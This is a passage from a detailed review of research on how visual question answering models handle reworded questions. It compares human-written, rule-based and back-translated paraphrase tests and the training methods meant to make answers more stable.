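| LXMERT, random weights | 81.86 → 75.73 | 43.38 → 33.86 | 55.54 → 44.36 | 63.86 → 54.79 | 9.07 |
| LXMERT, BERT weights | 83.22 → 78.80 | 44.32 → 39.25 | 56.28 → 47.55 | 64.86 → 58.21 | 6.65 |
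| LXMERT, fully pretrained | 88.56 → 83.32 | 55.88 → 50.63 | 66.90 → 57.42 | 73.61 → 66.27 | 7.34 |

LXMERT trained from random weights did about as well as BUTD on the rewordings, so a transformer was not enough by itself. Starting from BERT's weights instead added 3.4 points on the rewordings but only 1.0 on the originals. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that language pretraining helps, because both versions had the same architecture and VQA training data. The version with BERT's weights kept most of the benefit even though it could adapt to VQA v2's questions during training.

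Rewording lowered BUTD's score by 11.5 points on questions with "other" answers, such as objects and colours, but by only 5.5 on yes/no questions. A model that misreads a yes/no question still has a good chance of being right. SBERT reduced the drop for all three question types and nearly halved it for number questions.

Shah and colleagues had reported 51.22% for BUTD on the rewordings, 3 points less than Jolly and Kapoor found for nominally the same model. That difference is as large as the gain from SBERT. Jolly and Kapoor used 36 image regions and a different activation function, but they don't say whether this explains the difference. The gain from SBERT is still credible, because they trained both versions themselves. They also remark that BUTD with SBERT slightly outperformed BAN with cycle consistency, by 57.21% to 56.59%, but this comparison is less reliable because the scores come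 from different papers.

### What the question vectors suggest

To find out why SBERT helped, Jolly and Kapoor measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of each original question and its rewordings. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity was 0.91 for SBERT and 0.60 for the GRU. They concluded that most of the gain on the rewordings came from SBERT's more similar vectors.

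The encoder-swap experiment shows that changing the encoder raised accuracy on the rewordings. The similarity figures describe the vectors and only suggest a reason. SBERT's developers trained it to give similar sentences similar vectors, so a high figure is unsurprising. The figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated questions. A similarity of 0.91 would mean little if unrelated questions averaged 0.85, but it would be impressive if they averaged 0.2. Jolly and Kapoor don't report this baseline for either encoder.

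A stronger test would be to check whether a model fails more often on the rewordings whose vectors lie furthest from the original's. *PSF-Med* includes a similar test on medical models and found that the distance between a question and its paraphrase predicted whether the answer would change. This supports Jolly and Kapoor's idea, although the vectors came from a separate text encoder, not from the models answering the questions.

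Jolly and Kapoor also compared the vector of each full question with the vector of its keywords alone. The average similarity was 0.85 for SBERT and 0.64 for the GRU, and they suggest that SBERT handles rewordings well because its vectors depend mainly on keywords. That would reduce the effect of filler such as "can you tell me", but it could also hide differences in meaning. Kant and colleagues used SBERT to filter machine-made paraphrases, keeping only those with a similarity of at least 0.95. Their printed examples include "What is the meaning of the oven?" as a paraphrase of "What is in the oven?" If that paraphrase passed the filter, the two questions had an SBERT similarity of at least 0.95 despite their different meanings.

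### Are the rewordings unlike the training questions?

Jolly and Kapoor attribute part of the accuracy drop to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training and test questions. As evidence, they cite the difference in question lengths between VQA v2 and VQA-Rephrasings.

Later measurements suggest that the shift is real but modest. In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculated how far the questions in several datasets lie from VQA v2's training questions. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training data spread in each direction.

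| Test questions | Distance from the training questions |
|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation set | 38.70 |
| VQA-CE, a selection of VQA v2 validation questions | 40.19 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 40.84 |
| VizWiz, OK-VQA and TextVQA, built from other sources | 46.25 to 48.20 |

VQA-CE consists of unaltered VQA v2 questions, chosen because common shortcuts give the wrong answer. On average, they are almost as far from the training questions as those in VQA-Rephrasings are, but some individual rewordings could still be very unusual.

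Question length alone probably explains little of the drop. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, trained a model with artificial noise in its word vectors, then lengthened the training questions by also inserting placeholders for missing words at random. The placeholders raised accuracy on the collection only from 65.36% to 65.63%. Because they aren't real words, training on longer natural questions might help more.

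The distribution-shift explanation fits the results for BERT and SBERT, because an encoder pretrained on more text should encounter fewer unfamiliar phrasings. But it doesn't identify which unfamiliar features cause the errors. Researchers could test it by sorting the rewordings by how closely they resemble training questions and checking whether accuracy falls as the resemblance decreases. Jolly and Kapoor report no such test. Some of the drop must also have other causes, since some rewordings change the meaning of the question.

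### Pretraining on images and text

The fully pretrained LXMERT was by far the most accurate model that Jolly and Kapoor tested, but it was still 7.3 points less accurate on the rewordings than on the original questions. Its extra pretraining raised accuracy by 8.8 points on the originals and 8.1 on the rewordings, compared with the version that started from BERT's weights, so the gap widened slightly.

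These scores are probably too high. Li and colleagues point out that LXMERT's pretraining included data from the VQA v2 validation set, the source of the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings. Jolly and Kapoor kept the validation set out of their own training but started from the published LXMERT weights, so the model had probably already seen many of the original questions with their answers. The rewordings have the same answers.

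The results of Li and colleagues are consistent with such a leak. LXMERT scored slightly lower than UNITER, a similar pretrained transformer, on the official VQA v2 test (72.31% against 72.70%), but higher on VQA-Rephrasings (67.20% against 64.56%). The leak may also have widened the gap between originals and rewordings, because LXMERT could have memorised answers to the exact original wordings. The leak doesn't affect the versions that started from random weights or from BERT.

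### Training on paraphrases

In a 2020 paper that appeared at a conference in 2021, Kant and colleagues started from a transformer with a pretrained question encoder and added paraphrases to its training data. They made the paraphrases by back-translation with 88 pairs of translation models, which produced an average of 27 different versions of each question. They filtered these with SBERT and kept up to three per question, bringing the training set to about 1.6 million examples.

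Ordinary training treats each paraphrase as a separate question that happens to have the same answer. Kant and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which makes the model compare examples with one another. The model first turns each image and question together into one vector. For an example *i* and another example *p* that should be close to it, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sᵢₚ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

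Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over all other examples in the batch, and *τ* is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small only when *i* is much more similar to *p* than to most of the batch, so minimising it pulls matching examples together and pushes the rest apart.

Two paraphrases of a question about the same image count as a match, and so do any two questions with the same answer. "Is the dog atop a sofa?" and "Is there broccoli in the picture?" match if the answer to both is "yes". Kant and colleagues argue that matching such different questions does no harm, because the loss applies only to the last vector before the answer and the model can still process the questions differently up to that point. They also gave paraphrases 20 times the weight of other matches.

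Many of the non-matching examples were deliberately difficult. Some were different questions about the same photograph, and others were nearly identical questions about different photographs. For example, the answer to "What's in the oven?" is "pot" for one photograph, while the answer to "What is in the oven?" is "turkey" for another. The model has to use the image to tell them apart. Training alternated between three ordinary updates and one contrastive update.

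The table breaks down the improvement over BAN, the most accurate of the models from 2018 that Shah and colleagues tested.

| Model | CS(3) | CS(4) | Gain in CS(4) | Accuracy on VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 47.45% | 39.87% | | 66.04% |
| Transformer with a pretrained question encoder | 55.10% | 51.82% | 11.95 | 66.46% |
| The same, with back-translated questions | 55.53% | 52.36% | 0.54 | 66.31% |
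| The same, with the contrastive loss | 57.08% | 53.99% | 1.63 | 66.98% |

The change of model accounts for 12 of the 14 points gained on CS(4). BAN's score is uncertain because it comes from one of the inconsistent rows in the 2019 table, but the change of model accounts for a similar share of the gain on CS(3), 7.7 of 9.6 points.

The transformer was hardly more accurate than BAN on ordinary validation questions, so better general accuracy can't explain most of its advantage. Its pretrained question encoder is a likely reason, especially since LXMERT without pretraining had shown no advantage over BUTD. But the transformer also used a newer object detector and combined the question with the image differently. Kant and colleagues didn't test it with a question encoder trained from scratch, so it's unclear from their results how much the pretraining contributed.

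Back-translation may have added so little because the paraphrases were too close to the originals. Many differ only slightly, such as "What's the dog doing?" for "What is the dog doing?" All the paraphrases had an SBERT similarity of at least 0.95 to the original question, whereas Jolly and Kapoor found an average of 0.91 for the human rewordings. A pretrained encoder may also have already handled such small changes.

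The contrastive loss helped more, but only part of its gain depended on emphasising paraphrases. When Kant and colleagues gave paraphrases the same weight as other matches, CS(4) was still 53.36%, a full point above the version without the contrastive loss. Choosing difficult non-matching examples rather than random ones added about 0.6 points. These differences are small, and the published tables give only one score for each setup.

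The order of training also mattered. When all the contrastive training was completed before the model was taught to answer questions, CS(4) was 49.20%, lower than without any contrastive training. Giving the contrastive loss 90% of the weight in a combined objective produced an even lower CS(4) of 40.68% and a validation accuracy of 51.03%. The model evidently needs to be trained regularly on choosing answers as well as on grouping questions.

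### Larger pretrained models

Li and colleagues obtained higher scores without training on any paraphrases. They tested UNITER, a transformer pretrained on images paired with text, in a 12-layer "base" and a 24-layer "large" version. They also tested two methods that train a model on deliberately altered inputs. VILLA repeatedly calculates which small change to the word and image vectors would most increase the model's error. MANGO, their own method, trains a small second network to produce such changes, which is faster. MANGO also randomly hides image regions and inserts placeholders into the question.

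| Model | Accuracy | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | CS(4)/CS(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER base | 64.56% | 71.29% | 63.95% | 59.48% | 56.31% | 0.79 |
| VILLA base | 65.35% | 72.18% | 65.28% | 60.99% | 57.93% | 0.80 |
| MANGO base | 65.80% | 72.66% | 66.03% | 61.92% | 58.95% | 0.81 |
| UNITER large | 67.64% | 74.44% | 67.93% | 63.85% | 60.86% | 0.82 |
| VILLA large | 68.16% | 74.93% | 68.65% | 64.61% | 61.61% | 0.82 |
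| MANGO large | 68.33% | 75.20% | 69.21% | 65.38% | 62.58% | 0.83 |

Even the base version of UNITER, with ordinary training on VQA v2, had a higher CS(4) than the best model of Kant and colleagues. The ratio of CS(4) to CS(1) was 0.79 for both models and 0.61 for BAN, so UNITER was about as stable as Kant and colleagues' model relative to its accuracy. UNITER had more layers and more pretraining, so the comparison can't show which raised its score.

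Li and colleagues reported that MANGO large beat BAN with cycle consistency by 11.74 points in accuracy, 68.33% to 56.59%. But BAN's figure covers only the rewordings, while MANGO's seems to cover all 162,000 wordings, including the originals. BAN with cycle consistency averaged 58.91% over all wordings, so the gain was about 9.4 points. The two models' CS(1) scores, which include the originals for both, also differ by 9.4 points.

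Perturbing the inputs made answers more stable. The full method reduced the share of groups with both right and wrong answers from about 27% to 24%, while the share with no right answer stayed at about 17%. Practice with varied language does not fully explain the improvement, because perturbing the images helped almost as much as perturbing the text. For UNITER base, perturbing only the image vectors and hiding image regions raised accuracy from 64.56% to 65.51%, while perturbing only the word vectors and inserting placeholders raised it to 65.63%.

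MANGO large still had mixed results in about 22% of groups. Li and colleagues describe such models as far from human performance in robustness, although the collection has no human score for comparison.

### Use of the collection since 2020

Changed answers can also indicate that a model is likely to be wrong. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu used the same selection of about 40,000 VQA v2 questions as Shah and colleagues, but with machine-made rewordings. They found that the more rewordings left a model's answer unchanged, the more often that answer was right. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the model BLIP could answer 25% of all questions while keeping its error rate to 20%. Among questions where its answer stayed the same across all five rewordings, it could answer 44% at that error rate. Checking for changed answers helped even though many of the rewordings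 weren't valid.

Researchers still use the human rewordings, mainly as one of several tests of how well a model handles unfamiliar data. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model from Google, on VQA v2. It scored 86.29% on the validation set and 78.90% on VQA-Rephrasings, which the best of their training methods raised to 79.48%. Their VQA-Rephrasings test set of 162,020 questions seems to include the originals. If the model scored the same on those as on the whole validation set, its accuracy on the rewordings alone was about 76%, a drop of about 10 points, as large as Pythia's in 2019. Recent results on other rewordings vary widely. In *OpenView*, machine rewording barely affected GPT-5's score, and the score of a specially trained Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 61.56% to 62.68%. But a model can change many of its answers while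 its accuracy stays stable. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about pathology slides changed 8–23% of their answers when the questions were paraphrased, with no detectable loss of accuracy. In *PSF-Med*, the rate of changed answers differed elevenfold between medical models, and rewordings such as "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" changed more answers than simple synonyms did.

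## Tests built from automatic rewordings, and why they gave different numbers

Shah and colleagues paid people to write and check more than 120,000 sentences. Other researchers of the same period used software to reword the questions, which is cheaper and gives more control over what changes. Their results varied widely. Substituting words by rule lowered models' accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, while rewording by machine translation lowered it by about nine. The human rewordings lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points in 2019.

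### Substitution by rule: VQA P2

Whitehead and colleagues built a test called VQA P2 by applying substitution rules to questions from the VQA v2 validation set. They took the rules for synonyms and phrases from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a collection of over 100 million paraphrases that software extracted from human-written text. A synonym rule replaces one word, such as "car" with "automobile". A phrase rule can replace several words and may have a grammatical condition. For example, "participating in" becomes "taking part in" if a verb phrase follows.

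They kept a rule only if PPDB listed the new wording as equivalent to the old one or entailed by it, with confidence above a set minimum. They also removed every rule containing a word outside the VQA vocabulary, so that the altered questions wouldn't introduce unknown words. A question could have several substitutions, but all of the same type. Each altered question kept the original's ten human answers.

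This produced 36,175 altered questions. Some of them swap a word for its antonym, using the lexical database WordNet ("Is the window open?" becomes "Is the window closed?"). The swap reverses the right answer, so these questions test something other than rewording.

Two of the four models that Whitehead and colleagues tested, StackNMN and XNM, are modular networks. A controller breaks the question into steps, such as finding an object and then describing it, and sets how much each of several small sub-networks contributes at each step. The other two are BAN, which Shah and colleagues had tested on the human rewordings, and LXMERT without its large-scale pretraining, which Jolly and Kapoor had tested on them. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after rewording, with the drop in brackets.

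| Model | Synonyms | Phrases | Human rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 66.3 → 64.5 (1.8) | 56.7 → 56.3 (0.4) | 65.0 → 55.9 (9.1) |
| LXMERT, not pretrained | 64.2 → 61.0 (3.2) | 54.7 → 53.0 (1.7) | 63.9 → 54.8 (9.1) |
| StackNMN | 63.5 → 61.2 (2.3) | 53.6 → 53.2 (0.4) | not reported |
| XNM | 65.2 → 62.8 (2.4) | 56.8 → 55.6 (1.2) | not reported |

Synonym rules hurt the performance of all four models more than phrase rules did. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that phrase rules mostly change linking expressions such as "be considered", which a model may ignore, while synonym rules also change the names of things in the picture.

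### Rules found by searching for failures

Two years earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had looked for rewordings that change a model's answer. Their program translated a question into Portuguese and French and back to produce candidate paraphrases. It scored each candidate by how likely the translation systems were to produce it, relative to how likely they were to reproduce the original question. It then tried the candidates on the model until the answer changed or their scores fell too low.

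One model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" The program derived general rules from such pairs, in this case replacing "color" with "colour". It discarded rules that often spoiled the meaning. Replacing every "What" with "Which", for instance, would produce "Which is he doing?", so the program allowed that change only before a noun. It then selected a small set of the remaining rules that changed as many right answers as possible without overlapping much.

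The program's automatic check that rewordings kept the same meaning was unreliable, so people made the final decision on which rules to accept. Twenty-six people with training in machine learning or language processing each reviewed 20 rules for the VQA model and accepted 8.69 of them on average. A typical rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"

Ribeiro and colleagues give the share of correctly answered validation questions that became wrong under each of four rules:

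| Rule | Example | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | Which color is the jet? | 3.9% |
| Contraction after "what" or "who" | Who's holding the baby? | 3.3% |
| "color" → "colour" | What colour is the tray? | 2.2% |
| Contraction after "where" or "how" | Where's the jet? | 2.1% |

Together these four rules changed more than 10% of the predictions. Each reviewer accepted up to ten rules, and these sets turned an average of 14.2% of right answers into wrong ones. When the same people wrote their own rules, while seeing a live count of the mistakes those rules caused, the figure was only 3.0%.

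The model was right 55.6% of the time, so losing 14.2% of its right answers amounts to about eight points of accuracy. That is close to the loss on human rewordings, but the two figures measure different things. Shah and colleagues finalized their questions before testing any model, so their figures measure the effect of a typical rewording from their workers. A search tries paraphrases until the model fails, and its chance of success grows with each one it tries.

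Ribeiro and colleagues also gave people ten attempts each at changing the model's answer to a question. People found a rewording that changed the answer and that other workers judged equivalent in 34% of cases, and the automatic search found one in 36%. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary rewording would change the answer.

The program selected the rules for the number of failures they caused on the same validation questions, so they would probably do somewhat less damage on new ones. But the percentages understate how often a rule overturns a right answer when it applies, because they are shares of all correctly answered questions, including those the rule leaves untouched. If a tenth of the questions contained the word "color", an overall rate of 2.2% would mean that the British spelling overturned 22% of the right answers it could affect. The count also leaves out wrong answers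 that became right, and the model only had to choose among four options. No simple correction would turn 14.2% into a figure for VQA-Rephrasings.

### Back-translation on a fixed sample

Tang, Ma and colleagues, in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, also translated questions into Portuguese and French and back, and used the same similarity score. They chose the highest-scoring paraphrase of each question without using the VQA model, and penalised candidates that differed too much from the original or contained unknown words. They called the results adversarial, although they didn't search for paraphrases that made the model fail. They therefore measured BUTD's flip rate of 36.72% on a fixed sample.

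BUTD's accuracy fell 9.3 points on the automatic rewordings, from 63.32% to 54.03%. On the human rewordings it fell 10.3 points in tests by Shah and colleagues and 8.9 in tests by Jolly and Kapoor, so an automatic test can produce as large a drop as a human one.

Some of that drop may come from bad paraphrases. Tang and colleagues asked four people to judge a sample of 100, and on average they judged 84% of them similar in meaning to the original. If the other 16% had a different meaning and BUTD got credit for none of them, that alone would lower its accuracy by about ten points, more than the whole drop. The actual effect must be smaller, because the original answer often still fits. Whitehead and colleagues complained of such changes in meaning in back-translated questions. They also occur in the training questions of Kant and colleagues, where "How many elephants are there?" became "How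 many elephants do you have?"

Tang and colleagues then trained BUTD on back-translated questions and on slightly altered image features. This version scored 65.16% on the original validation questions and 63.18% on their paraphrases, though it still changed 18.8% of its answers. The accuracy gap had shrunk to two points, so most paraphrases evidently still contained enough information to find the original answer. BUTD's earlier drop in accuracy probably came mostly from its unfamiliarity with the phrasing that translation produces, though the new version may also have learned to guess the original meaning of garbled questions.

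### What could explain the gap

The choice of models can't explain why human rewordings lowered accuracy so much more than VQA P2's substitutions. BAN lost five times as much accuracy on the human rewordings as on synonyms, and LXMERT lost almost three times as much. Both teams used the public code for BAN and got about 66% on the full validation set, so their versions of it were closely matched.

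The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference either. VQA P2 includes only questions to which some rule applies, while VQA-Rephrasings has one random question per photograph. But BAN scored about the same on the originals of the synonym questions (66.3%) as on the whole validation set (66.1%), so they weren't unusually easy or hard. A different mix of answer types wouldn't be enough to explain the difference either. Rewording lowers scores least on yes/no questions, and even on those LXMERT lost 6.1 points in the tests by Jolly and Kapoor, about twice its loss on synonyms.

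Both collections draw on the VQA v2 validation set, so automatic and human rewordings could be compared on the same questions, which would remove any difference between the samples. VQA-Rephrasings covers 19% of that set, so if the overlap is random, about 6,800 of the questions altered in VQA P2 also have three human rewordings. Whitehead and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Invalid human rewordings are harder to rule out as an explanation. BAN dropped 9.1 points on human rewordings and 1.8 on automatic ones. To account for the whole difference, about 11% of the human rewordings would have to change the question's meaning so much that BAN lost all credit on questions it could otherwise answer. That seems like a lot, but nobody has measured the real share. When Jolly and Kapoor gave BUTD a pretrained question encoder, its drop shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3 on the same rewordings,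 so invalid rewordings probably caused no more than 5.3 points of the original drop. They could have caused more if the new encoder also encoded some questions with different meanings too similarly, which would have helped BUTD on invalid rewordings.

One way to avoid this uncertainty is to check each rewording by hand. *When to Trust the Answer* (2025), a later test on images of surgery, rewrote the 35 questions of an existing benchmark and checked by hand that each kept its clinical intent, type of answer and object of reference. Checking 121,512 rewordings as carefully would take much more work.

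The remaining explanations are the number and kind of changes in each rewording, its vocabulary and its length. People often change a question's structure as well as its words. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the rewordings people wrote to fool their VQA model differed from the original by 18.1 characters on average, compared with 6.2 for those from the automatic search. One person turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?", a change that the translation-based program had not found.

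Combining more substitutions might not close the gap. The drops for synonyms and phrases add up to 2.2 points for BAN and 4.9 for LXMERT, still well below 9.1. Several changes in one question could do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but VQA P2 can't be used to test this because it never mixes types of change. It also has few changes of sentence structure.

Unfamiliar words could matter too, since the workers who wrote the human rewordings weren't limited to a set vocabulary. Ribeiro and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. No question in their model's training data began with "Which", and they suspect that "colour" caused trouble because the data came from Americans. After they added questions altered by the four rules to the training data, the error rate on a test of these changes fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. However, familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements could also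 cause errors, and the drop in accuracy on human rewordings doesn't show whether the words or their arrangement were responsible.

The evidence on length is also inconclusive. In *BinaryVQA* (2023), the model OFA correctly answered 72.3% of questions with fewer than eight words, but only 51.6% of those with more than eight. But the short and long questions were different, and longer questions often ask for something more complicated. A rewording can add length without making the task harder, as when "can I find" is added to "Where is the nike sign?" BUTD also lost nine points on the back-translated questions even though Tang and colleagues had favoured small edits, which further weakens the case for length.

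These three factors tend to occur together, so the published averages can't show the effect of each one, but a model's individual answers could. For example, if scores still fell by about nine points on rewordings no longer than the original question, length could not be the main cause.

### Training on the rules barely helped with human rewordings

Whitehead and colleagues also used their rules to train the modular networks. In a fifth of the training steps, on average, they paired a question with a version altered by one of the rules and penalised the model if its controller weighted the sub-networks differently for the two. They wanted the model to process a question in the same way whether it said "car" or "automobile".

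This worked well on VQA P2. XNM's consensus score for pairs, the share in which it answered both the original and the altered question correctly, rose from 68.8% to 74.4%.

| Type of pair | Ordinary training | With rule-based variants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 67.6% | 72.9% | 5.3 |
| Phrases | 60.7% | 61.8% | 1.1 |
| Antonyms | 76.0% | 84.7% | 8.7 |
| All pairs | 68.8% | 74.4% | 5.6 |

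On the human rewordings, XNM's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points and its consensus score by 0.4. Whitehead and colleagues attribute this moderate gain to the word substitutions that human rewordings also contain.

The large gain on VQA P2 is easier to achieve than it looks, because XNM's training used the same substitution rules as the test, although the test's questions and photographs were new. Part of the small gain on human rewordings may not reflect greater stability, since XNM's accuracy on the unaltered questions behind VQA P2 also rose, by 0.6 points.

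Training on rule-based rewordings seems to make a model less sensitive to the particular changes it was trained on. Ribeiro's and Tang's teams saw similar improvements when they trained and tested on the same kind of automatic rewording, but neither team tested its retrained model on VQA-Rephrasings. Whitehead's team did, and little of the improvement carried over. They used a single random seed for every model, so a gain of 0.4 points could also be due to chance.
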